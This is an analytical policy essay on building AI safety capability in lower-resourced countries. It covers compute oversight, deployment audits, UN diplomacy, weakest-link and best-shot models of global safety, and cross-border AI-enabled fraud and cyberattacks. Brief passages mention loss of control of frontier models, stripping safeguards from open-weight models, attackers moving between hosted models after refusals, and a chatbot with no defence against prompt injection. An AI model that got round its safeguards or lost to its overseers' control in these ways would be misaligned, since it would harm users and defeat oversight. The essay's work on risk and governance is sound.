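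Most of this work would happen in a few places, since most AI chips sit in large data centres that intelligence agencies can locate from satellite images and power use. Under the plan, inspectors would reach clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day. Finding clusters of 16 to 100 could take two years and would rely on national authorities that can trace sales records and search buildings. A state that cannot do this would need outside help. It lacks the power to enforce rules, which is part of AI safety capability but quite different from a laboratory for testing models.

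Control at the source may also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the requirement would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. A capability that needs 10²⁴ operations today would then need only 10²², which 16 H100s could perform in about a week. They would therefore restrict AI research as well, though they concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. If nobody can stop the research, someone will be able to build a dangerous model in more countries, and the case for concentrating on today's leaders will weaken.

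### Four roles for countries outside the frontier

Abungu, Malonza and Adan challenge the assumption that Global South countries can play only a marginal part in preventing an AI catastrophe. They name four ways these countries could matter, some of which have held up better than others since the paper was written.

The first is hosting the computers companies use to train AI. In 2023 India had a supercomputer, AIRAWAT, that ranked 75th in the world, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data-centre capacity there. A host government could inspect data centres at random, fine companies that failed to report large training runs, and cooperate with American regulators. But Abungu and colleagues concede that American regulation is probably the main way to control American companies.

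Training has since grown in scale, so fewer countries can host it. Abungu and colleagues used a minimum of about 10 megawatts for a data centre that could train the most capable models. At 700 watts each, the figure Scher and colleagues give for an H100, the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus would draw about 140 megawatts before cooling. India may still be an important host, but a lower-resourced state with an unreliable power grid almost certainly won't be.

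The second role depends on labour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they preferred. OpenAI hired a firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data, and the firm reportedly paid its Kenyan labellers about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggest higher minimum wages and taxes on this work, which would make highly capable AI more expensive to build.

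This looks like the weakest of the four. Paying a thousand labellers ten times as much would cost about $40 million a year, whereas Chatham House notes that OpenAI's chief executive has projected that a future training run could need $100 billion in capital. Developers can also move the work to another country or replace some of it with feedback from AI. Because this training makes models less harmful, a tax on it might lead developers to do less of it. Higher wages would still be good for the workers, but they would provide local protection rather than reduce global risk.

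The third role, overseeing people who modify open models, has held up better. Some methods let people fine-tune a model, meaning train it further, cheaply and on modest hardware. Abungu and colleagues thought that developers in India and Singapore, among others, could produce powerful and possibly dangerous versions this way. They proposed that governments require people who fine-tune the most advanced models to assess the risks, and to get approval before release if the risk is high or very uncertain.

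Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only months, so the risk that someone will remove their safeguards matters more than it did in 2023. But that risk exists in every country with capable programmers, including the United States. Someone who removes safeguards on purpose is also unlikely to submit a risk assessment to the government. Scher and colleagues' treaty would miss most of this activity too, because it doesn't monitor training that uses fewer than 10²² operations. That leaves ordinary police work against people who misuse the modified models, which does depend on capability in the country where they operate.

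The fourth role is diplomatic, and it has the best record. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, India and others secured language under which richer countries take the lead in cutting emissions. In 2001, developing countries led by South Africa persuaded the World Trade Organization to confirm that governments could license copies of patented medicines for public health. A later decision let countries without adequate drug factories import such copies. Kenya's and South Africa's support for the Norwegian and Finnish call, and Barbados's summit, suggest that this role still exists in AI.

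These precedents are mostly about how countries share burdens and benefits, so they are weaker evidence that a coalition of poorer states can make great powers give up a technology they want. Poorer states' influence can also work against safety. Abungu and colleagues warn that if governments come to see highly capable AI as essential to development, they may support weaker international rules and relax their own. Chatham House similarly says that many Global South countries put access to AI infrastructure ahead of independent regulation. A few well-informed advisers in a foreign ministry might do more to counter this than a testing laboratory would.

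### Where the next dollar does more

The greatest danger may come from a few developers, but extra money won't necessarily do the most good there. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes. It doubts that substantive governance will come before a crisis. If Chatham House is right, a funder could spend heavily on treaty proposals in Washington and Beijing and change nothing.

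On this view, testing is a better use of resources than treaties because an evaluator with access to a model can find a fault without waiting for two rival powers to agree. For loss of control and biological weapons, another skilled evaluator would probably do more good at a body that has access to models before release than at a new institute without it. The advantage is smaller if the developer ignores the findings, or if the body already has more staff than it can use with the access it has.

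Evaluators in countries where people speak Zulu or Tigrinya may well be better placed to find unsafe answers in those languages. Evaluators in London or Washington have less reason to look for such answers, and few could read them.

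## The case for building capability for local protection and self-determination

Some advocates want every country to have AI safety capability even if it makes nobody abroad safer. They argue that it would protect people locally, because AI that nobody in the country has checked may already be causing people to lose money, benefits or medical care. They also argue for self-determination, the idea that a country should decide for itself which AI it uses and on what terms. These two goals usually favor the same policies, but a government that is free to choose may decide to adopt AI quickly and protect its citizens later.

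### Harms outside the safety agenda

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a model can do, such as deceive people or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks depend on who uses a system, whom they use it on, and what the people affected can do when it fails. Orembo, who sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, gives the examples of credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal, and medical translation that fails in a language nobody tested. A model could pass every frontier safety evaluation and still cause all of these harms.

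Orembo also thinks that common safety measures depend on working institutions. A company's report admitting that its software makes mistakes helps people in a country where journalists read such reports and courts hear complaints, but it may change nothing elsewhere.

Orembo lists kinds of harm but doesn't document cases. Two examples are the UN panel's Tigrinya mistranslations and the misuse of a facial recognition system in Buenos Aires. Police there were allowed to use the system only to find people on a list of fugitives, but court-ordered examinations showed that someone had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. In 2022 a judge declared the system unconstitutional.

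Okolo (2025) writes in *A new writing series* that the standard tests have a similar bias. Developers often report how a model does on the American bar exam, and Okolo suggests adding tests such as the West African school-leaving exam. Okolo also points out that AI disproportionately harms poor and minority communities in rich countries, as well as people in the Global South.

### Fewer than twenty audits in ten years

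*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this critique. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, and hardly anyone has independently checked them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the new AI safety institutes won't check them, because their mandates cover frontier models and leave out the systems that already allocate welfare or flag children as being at risk. Most of the Global South lacks the other layers of scrutiny that rich countries have.

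Researchers at Eticas looked for independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use in the Global South and found fewer than twenty published in ten years. The true number of audits is higher, since Eticas itself carried out two that its clients never released. The researchers contrast their count with the 524 firms that sell AI assurance in the UK, but that compares audits with companies. Brazil's national AI plan is better evidence. It commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than half of one percent for oversight.

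Their best evidence comes from one of the unreleased audits, which examined a model that scores children in a Latin American country using 280 variables and data on 3.9 million children. Local childhood offices are supposed to use the scores to find children whose rights are at risk, but the model predicts which children will enter a protection programme that separates them from their families, because that was the easiest outcome to predict. It therefore tends to miss children whom the state has never noticed.

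The model's headline score was 0.94, which means that if you picked one child who was later separated and one who was not, the first would have the higher score 94 percent of the time. But only about 3 in 1,000 children are separated. Alerts go to roughly the top five percent of scores, a group that included 73 percent of the children who were later separated. Among 100,000 children, the model would flag 5,000, including about 219 of the 300 who were later separated, and miss the other 81. About 96 percent of its alerts would be for children who were not separated.

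The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its developers had not trained it on anyone that age. Indigenous children got higher risk scores even though the developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model.

Eticas delivered this audit in March 2020. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether anyone acted on it. Confidentiality prevents them from naming the country, so outsiders cannot check their findings. A client did publish their audit of Robot Laura, software that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is getting worse. Using 2,874 records from one hospital, they found that the software underestimated risk most often for younger women.

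Their figures on the safety institutes are weaker. They write, without citing a source, that the international network has eleven members, of which only Kenya and Singapore are from the Global South, and that the institutes have an average budget of $10 million. The UK's AI Security Institute lists ten members, and Singapore is one of the richest countries per head. The average also hides large differences, since the UK committed several times that amount to its own institute. They leave out India, which Okolo says launched an institute in January 2025. They also credit the network with the International AI Safety Report, though they name a UK government department as the publisher in their own reference list.

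These errors do little damage to the main argument. The claim that none of the institutes is designed to look at systems in use is too sweeping, though, because Singapore's has written guidance on testing whole systems as users encounter them. Guidance still falls far short of auditing a welfare office. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call this the most consequential gap in AI accountability in the Global South. They may be right, but fewer than twenty audits are not enough to establish it.

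They propose that development banks and foundations fund AI only on the condition that it is independently evaluated and the results are published. Eticas sells audits, so it would probably benefit. They say the gap is fundamentally a funding problem and that capacity will follow once someone pays. Yet they also describe state capacity as the binding constraint, since a landslide warning is useless if nobody can carry it to the village. The child-welfare case suggests that both money and institutions matter, because a funder prompted a competent audit but, as far as anyone can tell, no child was better protected as a result.

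### Does safety help a country develop?

A poor country that pays for AI audits has less money for clinics and power lines. In *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, Wiaterek and Perlo (2025) argue that the trade-off between safety and innovation is a false dichotomy, since safety laws and trained staff prepare a country to develop an AI industry. People also need to trust AI before they will use it, and that trust depends on safeguards that suit local conditions.

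In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) illustrate the argument with three cases, the first of which is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines. The plant cost over $2 billion and never operated, which they blame on a failure to consider local risks, such as limited engineering capacity. But the government abandoned the plant in 1986, after the Marcos regime fell and the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and amid allegations of corruption. The case shows that discovering safety problems late is expensive, but early safety work might still not have produced a successful plant.

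Wiaterek and colleagues attribute the rapid spread of M-PESA, Kenya's mobile money service, to strong security and institutional backing, which reassured users. That is plausible, but people who favour light regulation also cite M-PESA. Kenya's central bank let it launch in 2007 with a letter of no objection, and detailed rules for mobile money came years later. The case is better evidence for a few well-chosen checks than for a full regulatory system. Wiaterek and colleagues also say that public trust in AI is already high in Global Majority countries, so distrust can't be what is holding back adoption there. Safeguards might still stop that trust from collapsing after a scandal.

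The last case is India's digital public infrastructure, the shared systems on which public services run. The case is mostly evidence that India gained diplomatic influence by promoting safeguards, because there is no estimate of how those safeguards affected growth.

Their cost figures also need care. They say that cybercrime cost African nations 10 percent of GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021. These numbers cannot both be right, because the continent's GDP was well over $2 trillion, which makes $4.12 billion about 0.2 percent of GDP at most. Their figure for Costa Rica, where a 2022 ransomware attack cost about 2.4 percent of annual GDP, is more useful, though it supports spending on computer security in general.

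The evidence is better for the narrower claim that early checks are cheap and find problems worth fixing. Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas worked with the German development agency GIZ to assess thirteen AI systems in Africa and Asia Pacific, and found material risks in all of them. Its advice for a Ugandan system that estimates coffee yields included removing farmers' personal details before releasing any data. But Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that teams that followed such advice gained no certificate, contract or better funding. This suggests that safety work does not reliably pay for itself, so teams need more encouragement to do it.

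### Who sets the pace

In September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the UN Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI. Dar took calls for pacing seriously and wanted guardrails and human control, but he worried that if a few countries set the pace and restricted everyone else, safety could become a "strategy of technological exclusion" (Geo News, 2026, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*).

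Whether pacing amounts to gatekeeping depends on what it slows. If American developers delay their next model by a year, a hospital in Lahore still has the models it uses today, but limits on chips or access could restrict which models it can use. Dar's warning therefore applies to the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which would restrict both chips and training runs in other countries. It applies much less to the Norwegian and Finnish call for testing before release, as long as models that pass are available everywhere.

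At the same Security Council meeting, the United States rejected international controls on AI while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Pakistan is a founding member of a China-led AI cooperation organisation, so its position also fits its alliances. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a hard choice for many countries between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones, neither of which they fully control.

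Other governments asked for a say over AI but for little protection from its risks. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate pre-emptively. India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models and deploy them according to its own priorities.

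Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, found a similar pattern in Africa. They read 35 speeches and statements from ten governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries. They rated emphasis on development high in all thirteen strategies and attention to safety low in six. When governments discussed safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias and lost jobs, and said little about frontier models. These ratings are judgements about public documents, which may not match what governments do. But *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) cites an index that found evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries.

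Many of the governments that donors would support mostly want AI itself, which complicates the argument that donors should fund local protection because governments want it. A donor who respects self-determination may have to pay for things that do little for safety, or work with courts, universities and civil society groups that care more about safety than government ministries do.

### The case for faster diffusion

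Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, thinks the greater danger is that poor countries will get AI too slowly. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Brad Smith* (2026) reports that he compared AI with electricity, which 700 million people still lack after 144 years. Smith and Crampton argue in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* that unequal access to electricity widened the economic gap between the Global North and South, and that AI could do the same. They say people in the Global North use AI at roughly twice the rate of those in the Global South. Smith said in an interview with GZERO Media (2026) that in most of Africa, fewer than 10 percent of people use generative AI.

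Delay has a downside, since a village with no doctor may be better off with an imperfect medical chatbot than with nothing. But usage figures don't show whether the chatbot helps, and if twice as many people use a faulty one, about twice as many are exposed to its mistakes. Countries that adopt AI also need people who can check and maintain it, just as countries that built electricity grids had to train electricians and inspectors.

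Microsoft has a commercial interest here, since much of the $50 billion it says it is on pace to invest in the Global South by the end of the decade would presumably expand the market for its own services. Smith has said that the industry must be regulated for safety, according to The Irish Times' *AI’s impact on jobs market may take 25 years to play out* (2026). Microsoft is also helping to extend AILuminate, a set of AI safety tests, with 7,000 pilot prompts in Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Japanese and Korean. It and its partners are offering $5.5 million for data and models for African languages. Microsoft spent over a thousand times as much, more than $8 billion, on data centres serving the Global South in its last fiscal year.

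Developing countries have asked for more than access to AI. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called for institutions that can test and verify AI systems, and for an equal voice in setting standards. Delegations from 163 countries attended the dialogue in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs saw emerging agreement that countries need capacity as well as access, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

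### Where the money would go

People who want capability for local protection need not dismiss the other two views. Orembo calls the concerns about frontier models legitimate. Iluobe and Selvan think national governments cannot manage the long-term risks of advanced AI by themselves. They also connect present and long-term risks, because disinformation today can weaken the democratic oversight that a country will need later. Participants in the summer's international meetings generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators outside the safety institutes and more data on how AI performs in use, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

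The disagreement is over how to spend money. Suppose a donor has $10 million. To reduce frontier risk, it might hire evaluators at a body that sees models before release. To reduce spillover, it would pay for investigators in countries through which a lot of AI-enabled fraud or hacking passes. For local protection, it would start with the systems that have the most power over people's lives. It could pay for an audit of a child-welfare model, publish the results, and fund an office where families can challenge the model's scores. On this view, the office would be worth funding even though it would do nothing for anyone abroad.

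Local and frontier testing may compete less in practice, because they share some staff and methods. When Eticas assessed a chatbot that gives farming advice in Kenya and India, it checked whether the answers were based on reliable sources and whether someone could manipulate the model through its prompts. It found no structured defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, and no plan for AI incidents. Evaluators of frontier models need many of the same skills. The regional institute that Orembo proposes under the African Union would also pool scarce experts who could do both kinds of work.

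The overlap is much smaller for systems like the child-welfare model. Eticas needed confidential government records to audit that model, and it had to understand how officials decide to separate a family. Experience testing whether a chatbot can help make a pathogen would have been of little use. A donor who counts on shared skills might therefore pay for a small copy of the British institute and find, years later, that nobody has looked at the welfare system. Starting the new team on software its own government already uses would be safer. If that software includes a chatbot, the team will also learn some of what it needs to test frontier models.

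## Whether global safety depends on the weakest country, the strongest or the total

How much one country's AI safety capability helps people elsewhere depends on how national efforts combine. If a single unprotected country endangers all the others, a donor who wants to reduce global risk should start with the weakest states. If a few countries account for nearly all the danger, the donor should start there. (The case for local protection does not depend on the answer.)

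Economists studied this problem long before it came up in AI. A public good benefits everyone, including people who contributed nothing, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that other rules fit some cases better. His main example was Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island where each landowner builds a stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so a landowner gains nothing by building higher than the neighbours.

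### Minimum, maximum and weighted sum

Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the national levels of AI safety capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let S be the level of safety for the whole world. There are three simple ways to get from the national levels to the global one:

- Weakest link: S = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ). Global safety equals the lowest national level.
- Best shot: S = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ). Global safety equals the highest national level.
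- Weighted sum: S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where the weights w add up to 1. Every country counts, but some count more than others.

The economist Scott Barrett applied Hirshleifer's ideas to international problems in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). His clearest example of a weakest-link good is the eradication of a disease such as smallpox. As long as the virus spreads in one country, travellers can carry it to others, and every country has to keep vaccinating. The knowledge of how to make polio vaccine is a best-shot good, since researchers in the United States worked it out and the whole world uses it. The damage from greenhouse gases depends on the sum of all countries' emissions, because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. If a country's level is the percentage by which it cuts its emissions, its weight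 in the sum is its share of the world total. Todd Sandler, who wrote about regional cooperation for the same collection, has also used weighted sums. They suit problems like acid rain, where a power station upwind of a forest does more damage than one downwind.

The rule also affects how willing people are to contribute. A landowner on Anarchia who skimps on the wall loses protection too, and nobody else's wall makes up for it. With a best-shot good, everyone can wait for someone else to do the job. Hirshleifer therefore expected people to undersupply weakest-link goods only mildly and best-shot goods badly. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) with people who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

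This offers little reassurance about AI. The landowner who skimps gets flooded along with everyone else, but a country whose fraud gangs cheat only foreigners may lose little by leaving them alone. Other countries may be willing to act but unable to pay. Some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate smallpox, and Barrett calls the voluntary contributions from abroad miserly. The United States alone stood to save about $150 million a year once it could stop vaccinating, more than the roughly $100 million that all outside donors gave over the ten-year programme. So rich countries may not help the weakest ones even when doing so is an excellent investment for them.

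### An invented case with three countries

Suppose the world consists of three countries. Country A builds frontier models and has a safety level of 0.9, country B has a level of 0.8, and country C, a lower-resourced state, has a level of 0.2. Each country's weight is its share of the world's hazardous activity, such as risky training runs or AI-enabled fraud. The weights are 0.75 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.10 for C. All these numbers are assumptions. If a country's level is the fraction of the hazardous activity on its territory that it prevents, the weighted sum of the levels is the fraction prevented worldwide.

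| Rule | At the start | C rises from 0.2 to 0.5 | A rises from 0.9 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Weighted sum | 0.815 | 0.845 | 0.8525 |

Under the minimum, only spending on C improves global safety, and under the maximum, only spending on A does. Under the weighted sum, helping C adds 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03 and helping A adds 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375, so C is the better buy only if its improvement costs less than 80% as much as A's. That could easily be true, because C can still make cheap improvements, such as hiring its first few investigators, that A probably made years ago.

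Small changes to the weights can reverse the answer. If C had 15 percent of the hazardous activity and A had 70 percent, helping C would add 0.045 and helping A 0.035, so helping C would be better even if both cost the same. Nobody has measured these shares. They also differ from one risk to another, because a country with no large data centres can have no frontier training but a large share of telephone fraud.

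### When attackers can move

This example holds the weights fixed, but some of the people behind the hazardous activity can move. Suppose half the activity in A and B shifts to C, where the authorities stop less of it. The weights become 0.375, 0.075 and 0.55, and the weighted sum falls from 0.815 to about 0.51, although no country has become worse at stopping hazardous activity. If all the activity moved to C, the sum would fall to 0.2, the minimum. The weighted sum therefore moves towards the weakest link when attackers can choose where to work.

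Relocation also makes helping C more valuable. With half the activity relocated, raising C to 0.5 would add 0.165, almost nine times as much as raising A to 0.95. This is only true because C is the one weak country in the example. If forty states were all at 0.2, with equal shares of the activity, and a donor raised one of them to 0.5, the forty would prevent an extra 0.75 percent of the activity if no offenders moved. If the offenders in the strengthened state all moved to the other 39, the gain would be zero. The donor would have protected one state without reducing global risk. If global safety depended strictly on the weakest state, the donor could strengthen 39 of the forty and see no global benefit until the last one improved.

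The best evidence on this kind of displacement comes from tax evasion. In April 2009 the G20 countries threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to share bank information on request. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, studied the effect on deposits in 13 havens. When a haven signed a treaty with France, for example, French residents' deposits there fell by about 11 percent. But their deposits rose in havens that had no treaty with France, and two years after the crackdown began, the havens together held as much money as before. Some of this money belonged to companies rather than tax evaders, and the data could not separate the two. Havens could also meet their quota by signing with one another, and almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens.

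Johannesen and Zucman concluded that one "big bang" agreement covering many countries would work better than treaties signed one at a time. Governments later tried something similar, and more than 100 countries have committed to sending each other bank information automatically. *Evaluation of a new international policy instrument to curb offshore tax evasion* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2024) found that automatic exchange greatly improved compliance. Wide membership may not explain all of this improvement, because tax authorities can do much more with automatic reports than with a right to ask about people they already suspect. Broad agreements also have drawbacks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions slow negotiations and less room for countries to experiment with their own rules.

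Cybercriminals may not need to relocate, since they can pick victims in another country. The Hong Kong university HKUST (2017) describes a study of attacks that flood websites with traffic, recorded in 106 countries between 2004 and 2008. Attacks fell by at least 11.8 percent in countries that enforced the Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty on prosecuting such crimes and helping other countries investigate them. The number of victims rose in countries that did not enforce it. Attacks did not fall in countries that enforced the treaty but opted out of international cooperation. The researchers thought piecemeal enforcement had an ambiguous effect on cybercrime at best.

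Something similar may be happening with online scams. In July 2025 Cambodia began a year-long crackdown on compounds where gangs, often using trafficked workers, defraud people around the world. The operators have since regrouped in countries including Myanmar, Vietnam, Timor-Leste and Pakistan, according to *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026). The industry also uses AI. After a police operation against scam centres in September 2026, journalists at Phnom Penh's police headquarters tried out software for manipulating images.

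But not all of this is displacement. Amnesty International counted 86 compounds in Cambodia in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). Some of the increase may be large compounds splitting up, but the gangs clearly had not all left. The expansion abroad also began earlier. In 2025 a UN official told the German broadcaster DW that it was partly natural growth and partly "a hedging against future risks", so some of the new sites would probably have opened without a crackdown.

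Gangs also choose countries for reasons other than weak policing. Investigators quoted in The Straits Times' *Sri Lanka emerging as a new base for Asia’s scam networks* (2026) think visa-free travel, empty buildings, fairly good telecommunications and an informal system for transferring money attract them to Sri Lanka. A country with worse policing and unreliable internet might get fewer gangs. A donor who wants to act before gangs move should therefore look for the countries they are likely to move to next, which may not be those ranked lowest on an index of AI safety capability.

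Companies can move too, for instance to avoid strict safety rules, but they have fewer places to go than gangs because they need chips, engineers and paying customers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that uneven rules create regulatory havens, yet suggests that common minimum rules in the United States, the European Union and one other major jurisdiction would do much to deter such moves. This is a judgement rather than a finding, but it is plausible for companies that would lose their best markets by leaving. Common rules would do little to deter fraud gangs, because they don't need a licence to operate.

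Countries can also protect themselves from a weak neighbour. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, points out that a landowner on Anarchia can stay dry by building a wall along the border with a careless neighbour. If two people each own half of a square island, the careful one would need three side-lengths of wall instead of two. If the neighbour later decided to build too, they would have five lengths in total, when four would have been enough if they had cooperated. So the lowest wall does not have to limit everyone's protection, though a country that protects itself alone has to do more. A Japanese bank that delays suspicious transfers has a similar defence, because the delay protects customers wherever the fraudster is. An equivalent defence against a pandemic that someone started with AI's help is much harder to identify.

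### Which rule fits which AI risk

No single rule covers every AI problem. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (De Neufville, 2021) notes that some AI problems depend mainly on one actor's effort while others require many to contribute, and suggests a mix of solutions. Which rule fits depends on who can cause the harm and who can stop it.

Loss of control during development is close to a weakest-link problem, but only among the countries that have frontier developers. Suppose there are five such developers, four with a 1 percent chance per year of losing control of a dangerous model and a more careless one with a 10 percent chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 13.5 percent. Halving the risk at the careless developer lowers this to 8.7 percent, while halving the risk at one of the careful developers lowers it only to 13.1 percent.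 A country where nobody trains such models adds nothing to this risk, however weak its regulator, until someone starts training them there.

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, shows that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more people join, because a larger group is likely to include someone more careless. Growth in the number of frontier AI developers would therefore be a reason to worry. In Varian's model, taking more care than the least careful member is also wasted effort. Rival governments may reason the same way about AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that governments all profess support for responsible AI but delay or weaken concrete limits, because they think of AI as an arms race. Varian's model leaves out one good reason for care, which is that an accident may hurt the developer's own country first.

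When a developer hosts a model on its own servers, the model's safeguards apply to customers in every country. An attacker refused by one company can try another, so safety against misuse of hosted models depends largely on the least guarded model that is good enough for the attacker's purpose. The weak link is a company, and better regulation in the attacker's country does not strengthen it. Other countries can still help by catching offenders and by reporting holes in the safeguards, like the one Zulu speakers could find in GPT-4.

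Open-weight models are different because nobody can recall them. Before release, everyone's safety depends on the developer that is least careful about what it publishes, so this is again a weakest-link problem among a few countries. After release, the developer's government has no more control over the copies than any other government. Safety then depends on the police where misusers operate and on their victims' defences. This is a weighted sum, and the weights can shift towards poorly policed places because misusers can move there. Better enforcement in lower-resourced states would probably do more for people abroad here than it would for any of the other risks. The effect would be smaller if most misusers stayed at home, as they might if they didn't expect their own police to catch them.

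Incident response combines several rules. Detecting a fault that shows up in many countries is close to a best-shot good, since one team that finds it can warn everyone. But sometimes only one country can give the warning. Barrett describes how the Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak secret, which left other countries unable to prepare, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world. International rules at the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. An AI incident inside a company could similarly stay hidden, however good the response teams are elsewhere. After a warning, each country has to clean up its own computers, so containment is closer to a weighted sum.

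Safety research that everyone can use is the clearest example of a best-shot good in AI. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in models and publishes it, nobody else has to discover it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint safety project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with its own computing power, access to leading models and many of the world's best researchers. On the best-shot rule, a joint project makes more sense than dividing the same money among fifty small laboratories.

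But people also have to use the research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers from around the world agree on, says that developing better tools does little by itself to get people to adopt good practices. The polio vaccine, for example, was a best-shot success, yet the World Health Organization was still trying to eradicate the disease decades later, because eradication depends on every country. Best-shot research also tends to serve the countries that can pay for it. Barrett notes that the United States had enough to gain from a polio vaccine to justify paying for it alone, but that rich countries have little reason to pay for vaccines against tropical diseases. Research on making models safe in Tigrinya could lack funding for the same reason.

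## How AI harms cross borders and where weak capability matters

Weak AI safety capability in one country could hurt people elsewhere in five ways. Gangs could run frauds from places with weak policing. Cyberattacks could spread through poorly defended computers. People could misuse open-weight models where nobody stops them. An incident could stay hidden until other countries had no time to prepare. Companies could move AI development or hosting to countries with lax rules.

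The evidence that weak capability in one country harms others is strongest for fraud, followed by cyberattacks. Weak policing clearly lets gangs defraud people abroad, though nobody knows how much AI adds. In 2017 a cyberattack spread around the world from one badly defended supplier, but it involved no AI. Open-weight models can now carry out serious attacks in tests, but it is conjecture that weak governments make such misuse more common. It is also conjecture that weak states hide AI incidents that harm other countries, or that AI companies move to escape safety rules.

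### Fraud from places with weak policing

An investment scam might start with a deepfake, a video in which AI makes a well-known person appear to recommend an investment. People who respond leave a phone number. Someone in another country calls them, wins their trust over several weeks, and gets them to send money, which passes through a series of bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets. The victim's local police have no authority where the caller works. If the caller's own police do nothing, the gang can carry on for years.

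In March 2025 the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, and its partners reported on a large leak of files from a call centre in Tbilisi, Georgia. The call centre's staff had taken about $35 million from more than 6,000 people since 2022, mainly in Europe and Canada. Some of the advertisements that drew people in were deepfakes of celebrities. Georgian prosecutors opened an investigation after the story came out.

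A competent fraud squad could have stopped this by raiding the office, social media companies by rejecting the advertisements, and the victims' banks by delaying the transfers. None of these steps required testing an AI model. AI safety capability includes handling incidents, so a unit that traced deepfake advertisements to their makers would count, but most of the work would still be ordinary policing.

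Sometimes the police could act but have reasons not to. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with running scam compounds that used forced labour. They seized about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth some $15 billion. They also alleged that two of the group's sites used 1,250 phones to run 76,000 social media accounts, and that the group bribed officials. The company denied wrongdoing. If the allegations are true, training local investigators would have achieved little while officials were being paid to ignore the compounds. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions, and in January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China.

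It is hard to tell how much of this harm depends on AI. The latest International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds AI-generated scams well documented but has little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Gangs already made a lot of money before they had deepfakes. AI probably matters most where it lets them work in more languages, because gangs in a badly policed town could then harm people in countries they could not reach before.

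Fraud is still the best reason to think that helping a weaker state can reduce risk elsewhere, because most victims live abroad. The benefit will be smaller if gangs move, as some did after Cambodia's crackdown.

### Attacks that spread through badly defended computers

A cyberattack usually begins when someone finds a flaw in a program and writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. The attacker then tries to reach other machines on the same network. A worm is a program that spreads this way by itself. If a country has many outdated computers, a worm has more places to copy itself, and attackers can use those computers to attack people elsewhere.

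Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a worm that hit more than 200,000 computer systems in 2017 and disrupted hospitals across England until a researcher found a kill switch. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, so the victims were largely organisations that had not installed it, many of them in rich countries.

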